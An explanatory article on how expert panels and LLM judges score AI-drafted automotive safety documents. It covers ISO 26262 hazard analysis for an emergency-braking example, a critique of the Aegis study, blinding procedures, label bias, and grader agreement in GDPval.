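# How Expert Panels and LLM Judges Score Safety-Engineering Documents

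## What safety deliverables are and why their quality is hard to score

Safety engineering aims to keep cars, aircraft, medical devices and other technical systems from injuring people. Engineers record much of this work in documents. Before a carmaker releases a new braking function, for example, its engineers write down what could go wrong, how bad it would be, what the system must do about it and why anyone should believe that it does. The documents that the safety process requires are called safety deliverables.

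Since about 2023, researchers have been asking large language models (LLMs) to draft these documents. The quality of the drafts is hard to judge because two competent engineers can write quite different hazard analyses of the same system and both be right. Some researchers therefore have practitioners score the drafts without knowing which system wrote them, and have another LLM score them as well. How much these scores mean depends a good deal on the documents being scored.

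### The deliverables, for one braking system

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, for example, monitors the road ahead and brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. It may fail to brake for a real obstacle, or it may brake hard when there is none, causing the car behind to run into it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) takes this example of unintended braking from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise without an equipment fault. If an electronic defect causes the same braking, the hazard falls under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The current edition is *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018).

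Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They combine malfunctions with driving situations to identify hazardous events, such as full braking for no reason on a busy motorway. They then rate the risk of each event and write a safety goal for it, such as "prevent unintended emergency braking".

Functional safety requirements turn that goal into things the system, or part of it, must do. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a typical example, "The System shall avoid unnecessary braking above comfort level in scenario Y", followed by the required level of rigour in brackets. Test cases then check whether the finished system meets the requirements. A tester might feed the controller a phantom radar echo at 100 km/h and set a limit on how hard the car may brake.

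Two methods of analysis supply much of the detail. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one component at a time, ask how it can fail, and trace the effects up through the system. For example, a radar might report an object that does not exist, causing the controller to brake the car. In a systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers model the system as controllers that issue commands, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) notes that this lets them find hazards that arise among components even when each works as designed.

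Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried STPA on an AEB system with ChatGPT. They list five steps: define the accidents and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, find their possible causes, and derive safety requirements. An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context, and the hazard it leads to. For the brake command, their baseline expert analysis has four entries: no command, a command when there is no risk of collision, a command given too late, and braking for too long or too short a time.

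An assurance case links the other safety deliverables. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The top claim might be that the AEB system is acceptably safe on public roads. Engineers split it into smaller claims, including one about unintended braking, until each is supported by concrete evidence such as a test report. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

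The other deliverables are also large. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) worked through the early phase of ISO 26262 for a function that keeps a car in its lane. They started with five vehicle-level hazards and ended with 53 failure modes, 48 unsafe control actions, 1,005 possible causal factors, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements.

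### From three ratings to an ASIL

The level of rigour in those brackets is the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. It runs from A, the lowest, to D, and an event that needs no ASIL gets the label QM, for quality management. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate) and S2 (severe and life-threatening, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or fatal).
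- Exposure is how likely the car is to be in the situation at all, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability is how well the people involved could still avert the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

After that the work is mechanical, because the standard contains a lookup table. For situations with the highest exposure, E4, it reads:

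| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | A | B | C |
| S3 | B | C | D |

Each step down in exposure lowers every cell by one level, but never below QM. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that produces the same results by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

In the example of unwanted braking on the motorway, engineers might agree that the car behind would hit hard enough for S2, and that driving with traffic behind is an everyday situation, so E4. They could still disagree about controllability, which here depends mostly on the driver behind. An engineer who thinks people follow too closely to stop in time would rate it C3, and the sum would be 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C. A colleague who thinks most drivers would manage to brake would rate it C2, which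 lowers the sum to 8 and the event to ASIL B.

Neither engineer has misread the standard, but their disagreement also affects the requirements below the safety goal, because the goal takes on the ASIL of the event and the requirements normally inherit the ASIL of the goal. At ASIL C, for instance, the standard highly recommends semi-formal notations for the software design, while informal ones are enough at ASIL B.

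Even with better data, a small difference in one measurement can change a rating. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, wanted to make the ratings less dependent on the engineers' experience. They switched off an AEB system in a vehicle simulator, ran the car through 12 standard test situations, and derived severity from impact speed and controllability from time to collision. They rated times under 3 seconds as C3, from 3 to just under 4 seconds as C2, and 4 seconds or more as C1. When the car ahead, 12 metres away, braked gently, the time to collision was 3.8 seconds and the result was ASIL A, but another 0.2 seconds would have made it QM.

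When the car ahead braked hard from the same distance, the result was ASIL D. Sini and Violante still chose ASIL B for the safety goal because they considered a driver who follows at 12 metres to be misusing the system. That is arguable, but Becker and colleagues take ISO 26262 to require the most severe ASIL found for each hazard, which here would have been D. Their own results also depend on a judgement about drivers. In a car that steers and controls its speed but still needs supervision, four of their five hazards go from ASIL B to ASIL D once they assume the driver has stopped paying attention.

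### Why matching text does not work

Machine translation researchers can score text with little effort by counting the word sequences it shares with a human-written reference. BLEU, the best-known metric of this kind, suits hazard analysis badly. An expert might write "unintended deceleration causes rear-end collision" where a model writes "the car brakes for no reason and the one behind hits it", which means the same but shares no words. Two risk tables that differ only in one rating, C2 in one and C3 in the other, overlap almost perfectly but can lead to different ASILs. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, object to BLEU because it does not measure whether an analysis is correct, whether a reader can trace it to its sources, or whether the proposed risk controls are any good.

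Any such comparison also needs a reference, and good ones are hard to find. Companies keep hazard analyses of real products in their own files. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, had to remove vehicle, project and supplier names from industrial HARAs before turning them into a benchmark. Published examples are easier to get, but a language model's training data may have included them, or something close to them, so a good score might reflect memory. This is a concern for AEB, which researchers like because it is so well known. Gangopadhyay and colleagues advise treating even a good expert analysis as a baseline for review rather than an answer key, and recording the points on which the experts disagree.

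A missing hazard is, I think it fair to say for most reviewers, harder to catch than a wrong sentence.

Omissions are harder to spot than errors, because a reader can see a wrong sentence on the page. All 12 test situations in Sini and Violante agree with the lookup table, so a reader who checks each row will find no error. Yet none of them covers unintended braking, which Sini and Violante openly excluded from the analysis. If a model omitted it by mistake, the table would look just as correct, but nothing would warn the reader of the gap.

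A reviewer has to redo part of the analysis to notice such a gap. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that an analysis covers every significant risk. The same presumably applies to a reviewer who reads a draft from top to bottom. Qi and colleagues sort risks by whether the safety analysts know of them and whether the language model can identify them. The model may identify a well-documented risk that the analysts overlooked, and the analysts may know of one that is too new or too specific for the model. If neither can identify a risk, no human or LLM rater will take off a point for its absence.

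In their experiments, prompts written specifically for STPA made ChatGPT's results more pertinent, but also tended to make them more conservative and less comprehensive. A rater who scores only the entries present would see the improvement but miss what was left out. Length also makes quality harder to judge. Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers of very long assurance cases may fall back on checking the presentation and give little attention to the argument.

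### What 90 papers have tried

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also reviewed the research on language models in safety engineering. They searched three literature databases, most recently in May 2026, and kept 90 papers from more than 200. They were after patterns relevant to medical devices and do not present the result as a full systematic review. They sorted each paper by its safety task and its main method:

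| Task | Prompting | Discussion only | Retrieval | Knowledge graph | Fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | 5 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| HARA | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Assurance cases | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| General safety analysis | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Fault tree analysis | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| STPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 26 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 90 |

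Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. "Retrieval" means the system looks up passages in stored documents and passes them to the model. A "knowledge graph" stores hazards, causes and components as linked entries, and "fine-tuning" is further training on examples of the task. Prompting alone is the most common approach overall, but only 5 of the 29 FMEA papers rely on it. The 26 discussion papers have no full implementation, so at most 64 papers have a complete system to evaluate.

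The reviewers criticize how researchers have tested these systems. Many of the case studies are small or public, and the public ones may overlap with training data. Many of the newer pipelines, which split the work into several steps or several models, have run on too few examples to show that the results are repeatable or useful to experts. The studies themselves report missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and weak mitigations. An expert often checks the output at some stage, but the expert's role is not always clear. These criticisms seem plausible, but the review counts tasks and methods and does not count evaluation designs, so it is hard to tell how common each fault is.

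As a remedy, they propose unpublished or newly built cases and measures suited to safety work. Coverage is the share of items in an expert reference that the system also found, and correctness is the share of generated items that experts judge to be right. Other measures count duplicates and unsupported claims, or track the time experts need for review. They have not yet carried out this evaluation, and most of it would still depend on expert judgement.

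### Raters, rubrics and samples

A study's expert panel is the group of practitioners who score the deliverables. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers instruct to score or rank another system's output. Both can work from a rubric, which is a written set of criteria and a scale for the scores. Using a rubric for a HARA, a rater might give one score from 1 to 5 for how well the hazardous events cover the relevant driving situations, and another for whether the severity, exposure and controllability ratings come with reasons.

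A rater scores an output sample, which is one deliverable from one run of one system. A model given the same description of an AEB system twice may well write two different HARAs, one that includes unintended braking and one that omits it, so a score for one HARA is not enough to score the model.

A study might use both experts and an LLM judge because experts know the work but have time for only a few documents, while an LLM judge can score hundreds at little cost. The researchers can then check the judge against the experts' scores on a shared set of documents before relying on it for the rest.

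## A blind comparison worked through: the Aegis study

In *Aegis*, Shi, Qi and colleagues (2024) built teams of language-model agents that write safety deliverables for an AEB system, and had both functional safety managers and an LLM judge score the results. The paper appeared in November 2024 in the industry track of EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference. It is an early example of the method, and its models, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4o, are now so old that the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The design is still worth examining in detail because it has most of the parts of a blind comparison and its weak points are fairly easy to see.

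### Three systems, three prompts and a baseline

Each Aegis agent is Qwen-Max instructed to play one role in a safety team. The smallest system, Aegis-Lite, has two agents. A "functional safety manager" does the HARA, uses a fault tree to find the underlying failures, and derives safety requirements from them. A "verification and validation engineer" then plans test cases for those requirements. Aegis-Pro adds a "functional safety expert", which criticises the manager's work and updates it. Shi and colleagues define this role as "more professional than the functional safety manager".

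Aegis-Max has the same three agents and two further steps. In one, the system searches a collection of regulations, best-practice documents and earlier requirements, and updates an agent's output with what it finds. In the other, it revises the output according to instructions for the agent's role, such as an instruction for the test engineer to consider whether the test cases cover enough. The agents work one after another and do not negotiate.

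The prompts went through three versions. The first only asked the agents to produce requirements and test cases. For the second, domain experts changed the wording, added example outputs, and directed the agents to VDA 702, a German industry catalogue of driving situations that helps engineers rate exposure. The third included review checks based on suggestions from the functional safety team. Shi and colleagues ran Lite and Pro with the first two versions and Max with all three, giving seven combinations of system and prompt.

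Each run of Aegis takes a description of the AEB function and produces 20 functional safety requirements with corresponding test cases. A worked example in the second prompt shows the expected level of detail. In the example, when the driver brakes harder than the AEB system does, the car's stability control must not limit the braking force to the level the AEB system requested. To test this, the driver approaches a stationary target and presses the brake pedal all the way, and the tester compares two named signals for one second to check that the car follows the driver.

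The baseline was a single solution from GPT-4o. To keep the comparison fair, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant documents and, by their account, the same prompts. The prompt they print resembles earlier versions of the manager's prompt. GPT-4o has to act as a senior analyst, define the item, derive requirements from a fault tree and decide the levels of testing. The prompt contains no review checks, and no second agent reviews the result.

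These choices limit what any difference in scores can show, even with perfect raters. Lite and Pro differ by one agent, the reviewer, so a difference in their scores is some evidence of its value. Max adds both retrieval and revision, so a higher score for Max cannot show which of the two helped. Max and the baseline differ in almost everything, including the underlying model. The study has no baseline in which Qwen-Max works alone, which would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the team.

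### What the raters had to check

Several automotive safety-testing experts, each with more than five years in the industry, wrote the rubric. They drew on ISO 26262, on a Chinese national standard for reviewing functional safety, and on their own experience. The criteria for requirements follow the order of the work, from system definition through the HARA and fault tree to the finished requirements. Six more clauses apply to test cases.

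Some of the criteria are so mechanical that a short script could check them. Others need an engineer who knows the function:

| Criterion | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|
| Each requirement has a unique ID | Look for duplicates |
| Each requirement has all its attributes, such as an ASIL and a safe state | Look for empty cells |
| The ASIL follows from the severity, exposure and controllability ratings | Use the lookup table |
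| A requirement that serves several safety goals has the highest of their ASILs | Follow the links and compare |
| Each fault in the fault tree has a requirement | Compare two lists |
| The severity, exposure and controllability ratings meet the standard | Judge the driving situation |
| The safety mechanism can detect the fault | Understand the design |
| The scenarios include all the typical ones for the function | Think of scenarios that are missing |

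The first five rows are the mechanical ones. In the example of unwanted braking on a motorway, a script can confirm that S2, E4 and C2 give ASIL B, but it cannot determine whether C2 is the right rating, which is what the two engineers disagreed about.

A script also cannot find what a draft leaves out, so a HARA that omits unintended braking can still pass all five mechanical checks. A thinner analysis can even do better on the check that compares faults with requirements. A draft that lists 5 faults and covers all of them passes, while one that lists 30 and covers 29 fails, though the second is probably more useful.

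Several criteria combine both kinds of check. For example, each requirement needs a time constraint with sound reasoning behind it. In the worked example, the limit is 100 milliseconds. Anyone can see that a limit is given, but only someone who knows how fast the hazard develops can tell whether it is short enough. Test cases also need both checks. Their expected results should include signal names, which is easy to verify, and their descriptions should be clear and unambiguous, which is a matter of opinion in borderline cases.

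The rubric also doesn't specify how to turn these checks into a score. It has no weights for the criteria and no description of what a 60 or an 80 looks like, so two raters could agree on every criterion and still give very different scores. For example, if a draft fails only on missing scenarios, a rater who weights the twenty or so criteria equally would deduct about 5 points out of 100. Another might consider a HARA that omits unintended braking unusable and give it 40.

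### How the managers and GPT-4o scored

For the human evaluation, Shi and colleagues recruited functional safety managers with more than five years' experience in the field. The managers scored the requirements and test cases without being told which system had written them. The evaluation covered "several (more than five)" results from the Aegis systems and one from GPT-4o, and the team reported an average score for each system.

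"More than five" could apply to each system or to all three together. The second is more likely, because the seven combinations of system and prompt yielded seven sets of results, and the appendix lists one evaluation spreadsheet for each of the seven and one for GPT-4o. If the team scored these seven sets, the averages come from two outputs for Lite, two for Pro and three for Max, and each average mixes outputs from different prompts. The averages are more reliable if the team scored more than five outputs per system.

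It is also unclear how the managers used the rubric. Shi and colleagues introduce it as the standard for the whole evaluation, but write that the team of managers assessed the content based on experience. The managers may have gone through the criteria one by one, or they may have kept them in mind and given an overall impression.

Shi and colleagues pasted the criteria into the prompt, so the automated evaluation followed the rubric more literally. They again asked GPT-4o to act as a senior analyst. They gave it five solutions at once and asked it to score each on a percentage scale, rank them from best to worst and give reasons. In a printed extract from its answers, the file under review is named "agent_4", so the judge apparently did not see the systems' names either.

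Shi and colleagues randomly selected 20 samples of generated content for each round of scoring. These samples may be individual requirements rather than complete deliverables, because one run of Aegis yields exactly 20 requirements and, in the printed extract, GPT-4o assesses a file one requirement at a time. One requirement is that the AEB system should brake only after it has accurately detected a risk of hitting a pedestrian. GPT-4o connects this requirement with the objective of avoiding unintended braking, comments on its accuracy and safety, and gives it its own score.

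If the 20 samples are single requirements, the judge's scoring was more detailed than one would expect from the number, but it covered fewer runs. The judge would also have had trouble with the criteria that matter most for safety, such as whether a set of scenarios is complete, because completeness can't be judged from one requirement.

The printed prompt also introduces the five solutions as "test cases" but lists the criteria for hazard analyses, fault trees and requirements. It includes none of the six clauses written for test cases. Shi and colleagues may well have used a second prompt with those clauses. If they didn't, GPT-4o scored the test cases by criteria meant for other kinds of document.

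### What Shi and colleagues concluded

GPT-4o scored Max highest of the three systems, followed by Pro and then Lite, and it also scored Max above its own solution. Shi and colleagues separately compared the three prompt versions for Max and concluded that refining the prompts helps. They similarly concluded from the managers' scores that Max did best and that tailoring the prompts to the task improved it further.

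The Aegis study plots the scores for requirements and test cases in separate charts, but its discussion covers only the order of the systems, without figures. It also omits GPT-4o's rank relative to Lite and Pro. The two evaluations thus agree on the winner and the general direction of the results, but a shared order among so few systems is weak evidence that GPT-4o scores as the managers do.

Shi and colleagues also leave out much of what a reader would need to weigh the managers' averages. They do not state how many managers were on the team, and they report no coefficient of agreement among them. One chart shows scores from members of the team, but they do not discuss how much the members differed or whether the differences between systems were larger than the differences between managers. If one manager generally scores 15 points below another, a gap of 5 points between two systems means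 little unless both managers scored both systems.

Some of their claims also go further than the scores. In the introduction, they write that the additional agent in Pro made the HARA and the requirements more accurate and reduced incorrect responses. They also write that retrieval and reflection in Max made the HARA more comprehensive and increased the coverage of the test cases. These claims may be true, and the managers presumably saw such improvements as they read. But the charts cover only requirements and test cases, so the HARA has no separate score, and the evaluation doesn't count wrong answers or measure coverage separately. The claims are best read as the authors' explanation of the scores.

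### How well the conclusions hold up

GPT-4o's "average" is the score of one solution, and a second run might have scored quite differently. Averaging over several Aegis outputs reduces some of this chance variation, but GPT-4o's score remains fully subject to it, however many managers read the document. The study therefore found only that Max did better than one particular GPT-4o solution. Whether Max would beat GPT-4o in general depends on how much GPT-4o's solutions vary from run to run, which Shi and colleagues did not measure.

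The ranking of Lite, Pro and Max does not depend on the baseline, so this problem does not affect it. But if each system produced only two or three outputs, the ranking would have a milder version of the same problem. The comparison of prompts would be affected most, because each combination of system and prompt would then have a single output, and one lucky result could make a prompt look better than it is.

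GPT-4o also judged its own work, and LLM judges tend to favour their own outputs. Shi and colleagues cite *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) as a precedent for using human and automated evaluation together, but its results ought to have made them cautious. Bran and colleagues compared GPT-4 alone with ChemCrow, which is GPT-4 with a set of 18 chemistry tools. Expert chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, and strongly preferred ChemCrow. A GPT-4 judge, told to grade like a teacher, preferred plain GPT-4 on average.

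The judge typically based its grades on how fluent and complete an answer seemed, and it missed factual errors that the chemists caught. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers, and is unusable as a judge where facts matter. GPT-4 also wrote ChemCrow's answers, so bias toward its own model family cannot fully explain the judge's grades.

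In the Aegis study, GPT-4o scored Max above the baseline, which was its own output. A bias towards its own work would have raised the baseline's score, so it cannot explain Max's lead, though it may have narrowed that lead or lifted the baseline above Lite or Pro. A bias towards answers that look complete is a bigger concern. In the chemistry experiment it worked against the system with tools, but in Aegis it would probably favour Max, which revises its drafts and fills in what is missing. It could also affect the order of the three Aegis systems, even though GPT-4o wrote none of their outputs. The managers' scores are better evidence on this point, provided that the managers read closely enough to catch errors of substance.

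The managers were not fully independent either, since the functional safety team both scored the results and suggested improvements to the prompts. Shi and colleagues built these suggestions into the third version, whose output the team also scored. A manager who asked for clearer test steps will probably be pleased to find them, and may guess which system wrote an unlabelled document.

This is arguably the right test for a company that wants drafts its own engineers will accept, because the team gave advice, the agents followed it, and the team liked the result. It is much weaker evidence that managers elsewhere would see the same improvement. A second panel that had not helped shape the prompts could have settled this at modest cost. In the existing data, the cleanest comparison is between Lite and Pro with the initial prompt, which predates the feedback. Max is harder to compare cleanly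 even with the initial prompt, because Shi and colleagues wrote its reflection instructions after engineers had commented on results produced without reflection.

The third version of the prompts raises a further problem. Its review checks look a good deal like the rubric:

| Review check in the third prompt | Criterion in the rubric |
|---|---|
| Are all columns filled? | Are the attributes of each requirement complete? |
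| Can each requirement be traced to specific hazards and safety goals? | Does each requirement have at least one corresponding safety goal? |
| Is the determination of the ASIL reasonable? | Do the ratings meet the standard, and does the ASIL follow from them? |
| Does each test case have a clear method and clear steps? | Does each test case include a test method, and are the steps measurable? |

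This overlap is not improper, since both lists reflect what ISO 26262 and ordinary good practice demand, and a requirement is better when an engineer can trace it to a hazard. But Max v3 had a checklist close to the marking scheme, and the prompt printed for GPT-4o did not contain these checks. That difference alone could explain part of Max's lead over the baseline. Shi and colleagues could have tested this by giving GPT-4o the same checklist and a second pass over its own draft.

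The overlap probably helps most with the mechanical criteria. An agent told to fill every column will do so whether or not the values are right, and its score can rise while the HARA still lacks the same hazards. Separate scores for the mechanical criteria and those that need judgement would have revealed this.

Agreement between the managers and GPT-4o does not answer the objection, since both presumably rewarded the same features. The study does support the more modest conclusion that explicit checks help agents produce documents that meet them. The objection does not apply to Pro's lead over Lite, because neither system ran with the third version.

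Shi and colleagues developed the prompts and evaluated the systems on a single function, AEB, and even the second version contains a worked AEB test case. They expect the approach to carry over to other safety work but leave that for future research. Until someone tries it on a function that the prompts have no examples for, such as a steering function, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from how the agents work together and how much from several rounds of expert advice about one braking system.

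## How outputs are anonymised and what blinding cannot remove

Shi and colleagues hid the systems' names, which is the easiest part of a blind comparison. Raters may still recognise a system by its style or hear a colleague's opinion before scoring, and the strictest rater may happen to receive most of one system's outputs. Each problem needs its own precaution, and some clues to a system's identity remain however careful the researchers are.

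### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose four systems have each written several HARAs for an AEB system, and a panel has to score them. A thorough procedure would go like this:

1. Remove names and metadata. The researchers delete system names from the text, the file names and the document properties, and give each HARA a random code. Raters then can't score a system's reputation instead of its work.
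2. Put the outputs in a common format. Every HARA goes into the same template, with the same font and column headings. Otherwise raters may learn to recognise one system's layout, or give a neat document credit for analysis it doesn't contain.
3. Randomise the order separately for each rater. A mediocre HARA looks better after a poor one, and people get tired. In random order, these effects fall on all the systems about equally.
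4. Balance the assignment, so that each rater scores the same number of outputs from each system. A strict rater then lowers every system's average by about the same amount.
5. Collect the scores before any discussion. If the most senior engineer speaks first, the others may drift towards that view, and five scores then contain little more information than one.
6. Reveal the identities last, after the researchers have locked the scores and decided which ones to exclude. Raters then can't revise a score that surprises them, and researchers can't find a reason to drop an inconvenient one.
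7. Ask the raters to guess the source of each output once they have scored everything. This removes no bias, but it helps to check whether the other precautions worked.

Hiding the systems' names does not prevent the bias that arises when strict and lenient raters are unevenly split between systems. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a lenient manager gives every HARA 70 points while a strict one gives every HARA 55. If the strict manager scores three of the first system's four HARAs but only one of the second system's four, and the lenient manager scores the rest, the systems average 58.75 and 66.25, a gap of 7.5 points.

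With four systems, a rater who guesses the source at random will be right 25% of the time, so a panel that is right 60% of the time has probably found some clues. But a rater who expects the newest system to be the best, and correctly sees which HARA is the best, can name its source from quality alone. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), on AI-generated art, reports that people tend to credit the works they like to humans, and that ratings and guesses are correlated whichever question comes first. It therefore helps to ask raters for their reasons, which can show whether a guess was based on style ("It always writes in the first person") or quality ("it found the motorway case").

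### How much a label changes a score

Removing the label is worthwhile only if labels affect scores. The experiments below concern personal advice, fiction and online content. None had safety engineers score technical documents, so they give only a rough idea of how a label would affect an expert panel's scores.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) has the most informative design, which varied the label and the true author separately. Of 500 participants, 255 read advice with an AI label and 245 read advice with a human label, and in both groups the real author could be either. Advice with the human label averaged 3.91 for overall quality, and advice with the AI label averaged 3.60. The gap was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings (Cohen's d = 0.26).

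The true author affected scores more than the label did. Texts by the language model averaged 4.05 and texts by humans 3.46, whatever the label. The label's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text. If the two effects simply add up, accurate labels would have reduced the model's lead from about 0.6 points to about 0.3.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar bias in judgements of literary style. Human raters chose the AI text 47.8% of the time when the labels were true, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that the AI text appeared to be human. The difference of 13.7 percentage points is again fairly small by the usual standards (Cohen's h of 0.28). The difference was similar when the researchers used plainer labels, and even when they credited the text to "an award-winning AI".

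Other results are weaker. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this reduction in a probability sample of UK adults, half of whom saw the text with an AI label, but it also cites earlier experiments that found no significant effect on credibility or quality. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

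Raters' beliefs about the whole set of documents may also affect their scores. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the set mixed human and AI work. A panel that knows it is comparing engineers with language models also knows that its set is mixed, and its members may start looking for the AI documents even if none are labelled.

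If a safety panel's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would be about 4 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar drafts. The risk is greatest when a human engineer wrote one of them. If language models wrote all the drafts, an AI label should lower every score by a similar amount. The remaining danger is that raters favour a particular brand, which these experiments don't measure.

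### GDPval, a large blinded comparison

The largest blinded comparison considered here, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), included human work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including engineering, nursing and law. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, released 220 of the tasks publicly and used them for the human grading. A typical one takes a professional about seven hours.

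The graders worked in the relevant occupation. They received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each of seven models produced three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each one with the human professional's, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The Aegis study, by contrast, had a single solution from its baseline. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Much stronger models have come out since, so the design is now more interesting than the scores.

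A grader's strictness affects rankings less than scores on a 100-point scale, because a strict grader is strict with both documents and the effect mostly cancels out. But a ranking doesn't show whether the better document is good enough to use, or how bad the worse one is. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to examine GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the experts marked roughly 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. The win rate counts such a failure the same as a loss over clumsy slides, which would be a serious weakness in a comparison of hazard analyses.

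### Style, length and layout

The GDPval graders could sometimes have identified which model wrote an output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not alter style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Leaving the em dashes in is defensible, but the researchers could have replaced the name "Grok" with almost no effect on the quality of the work.

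Raters also act on clues that mislead them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected that an AI had written comments labelled as human, because the comments seemed too polished or generic. Others took typos and emotional language as signs of a human author despite an AI label. A guess can affect a score whether or not it is right, so a panel that guesses no better than chance may still be biased, including against documents whose source it has misidentified.

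The content of a safety deliverable can also hint at which system wrote it. One system may fill in every column and always list 30 hazardous events, while another leaves blanks and lists 12. A rater who has seen two or three examples of each will probably notice the pattern, even when both use the same template.

Removing these differences too would often remove part of the quality being judged. Cutting the longer HARA to 12 events would hide its better coverage, and filling in the blanks would credit the weaker system with work it did not do. Whether to remove differences in layout is harder to decide. Patwardhan and colleagues counted layout as part of quality, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt that told it to check both correctness and layout raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Graders who saw only plain text would have missed at least part of that improvement.

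Converting files can also remove substance. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, notes that extracting a document's text loses its charts and formatting, while turning a spreadsheet into page images hides the formulas and can cut off wide sheets. An FMEA spreadsheet may calculate its risk numbers with formulas or contain typed figures, and the two look identical in a page image. Flattening a fault tree diagram into a list removes its structure.

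A reasonable compromise is to standardise fonts, cover pages and column headings without changing the length, the diagrams, the order of the argument or the links between entries. To test the effect of appearance, researchers could have one group of raters score the original files and another score the standardised ones. If the ranking of the systems changes, appearance accounts for part of the result, and the researchers have to decide whether it should count towards the score.

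### An automated grader for the same comparisons

Human grading on this scale is expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5. According to a later version of their paper, the grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable.

To measure agreement, they gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict *H* and an automated verdict *A* is then

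1 − |*H* − *A*|,

averaged over all the comparisons. Opposite verdicts count as 0, and a tie against a clear preference counts as 0.5. The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The gap of 5 points is larger than it looks, because a grader would get 50% by tossing a coin between the two deliverables. The experts are 21 points above chance and the automated grader is 16 above. The grader also agreed less well with the experts on work by the stronger OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with the tendency of language models to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably, and they still recommend human experts as the main method.

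Later researchers have mostly tried to remove known biases. *RRSI* (2026) had three models of different origin judge each pair in both orders and took the majority verdict. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also lists a panel of judges for the company's version of GDPval. The prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026) forbids the judge to infer a model's identity from style, file names or metadata. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it leaves those clues in the outputs, and LLM judges can be sensitive to the exact wording of their instructions.

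Two newer agreement figures are higher than 66%, but neither is clear evidence of a better grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) masked the identities in GDPval comparisons, balanced the positions of the two candidates and used a newer Gemini model as the judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The paper also counted wins and ties together, so its figure isn't on quite the same scale as the 66%.

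Singh and colleagues used the GDPval formula and found 96.2% agreement between their automated grader and experts who did not know which model had done the work. The experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, which explains most of the grader's high agreement with them. Graders in this study checked whether one document met specific criteria, such as a calculated value within a stated tolerance, rather than choosing the better of two documents. Agreement would probably be similar for checking whether every hazardous event in a HARA has an ASIL, but not for judging which of two HARAs is better. Even on the easier task of checking criteria, the automated grader passed about 7% of those that most of the experts had marked as failed.

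### Scoring before seeing the judge's score

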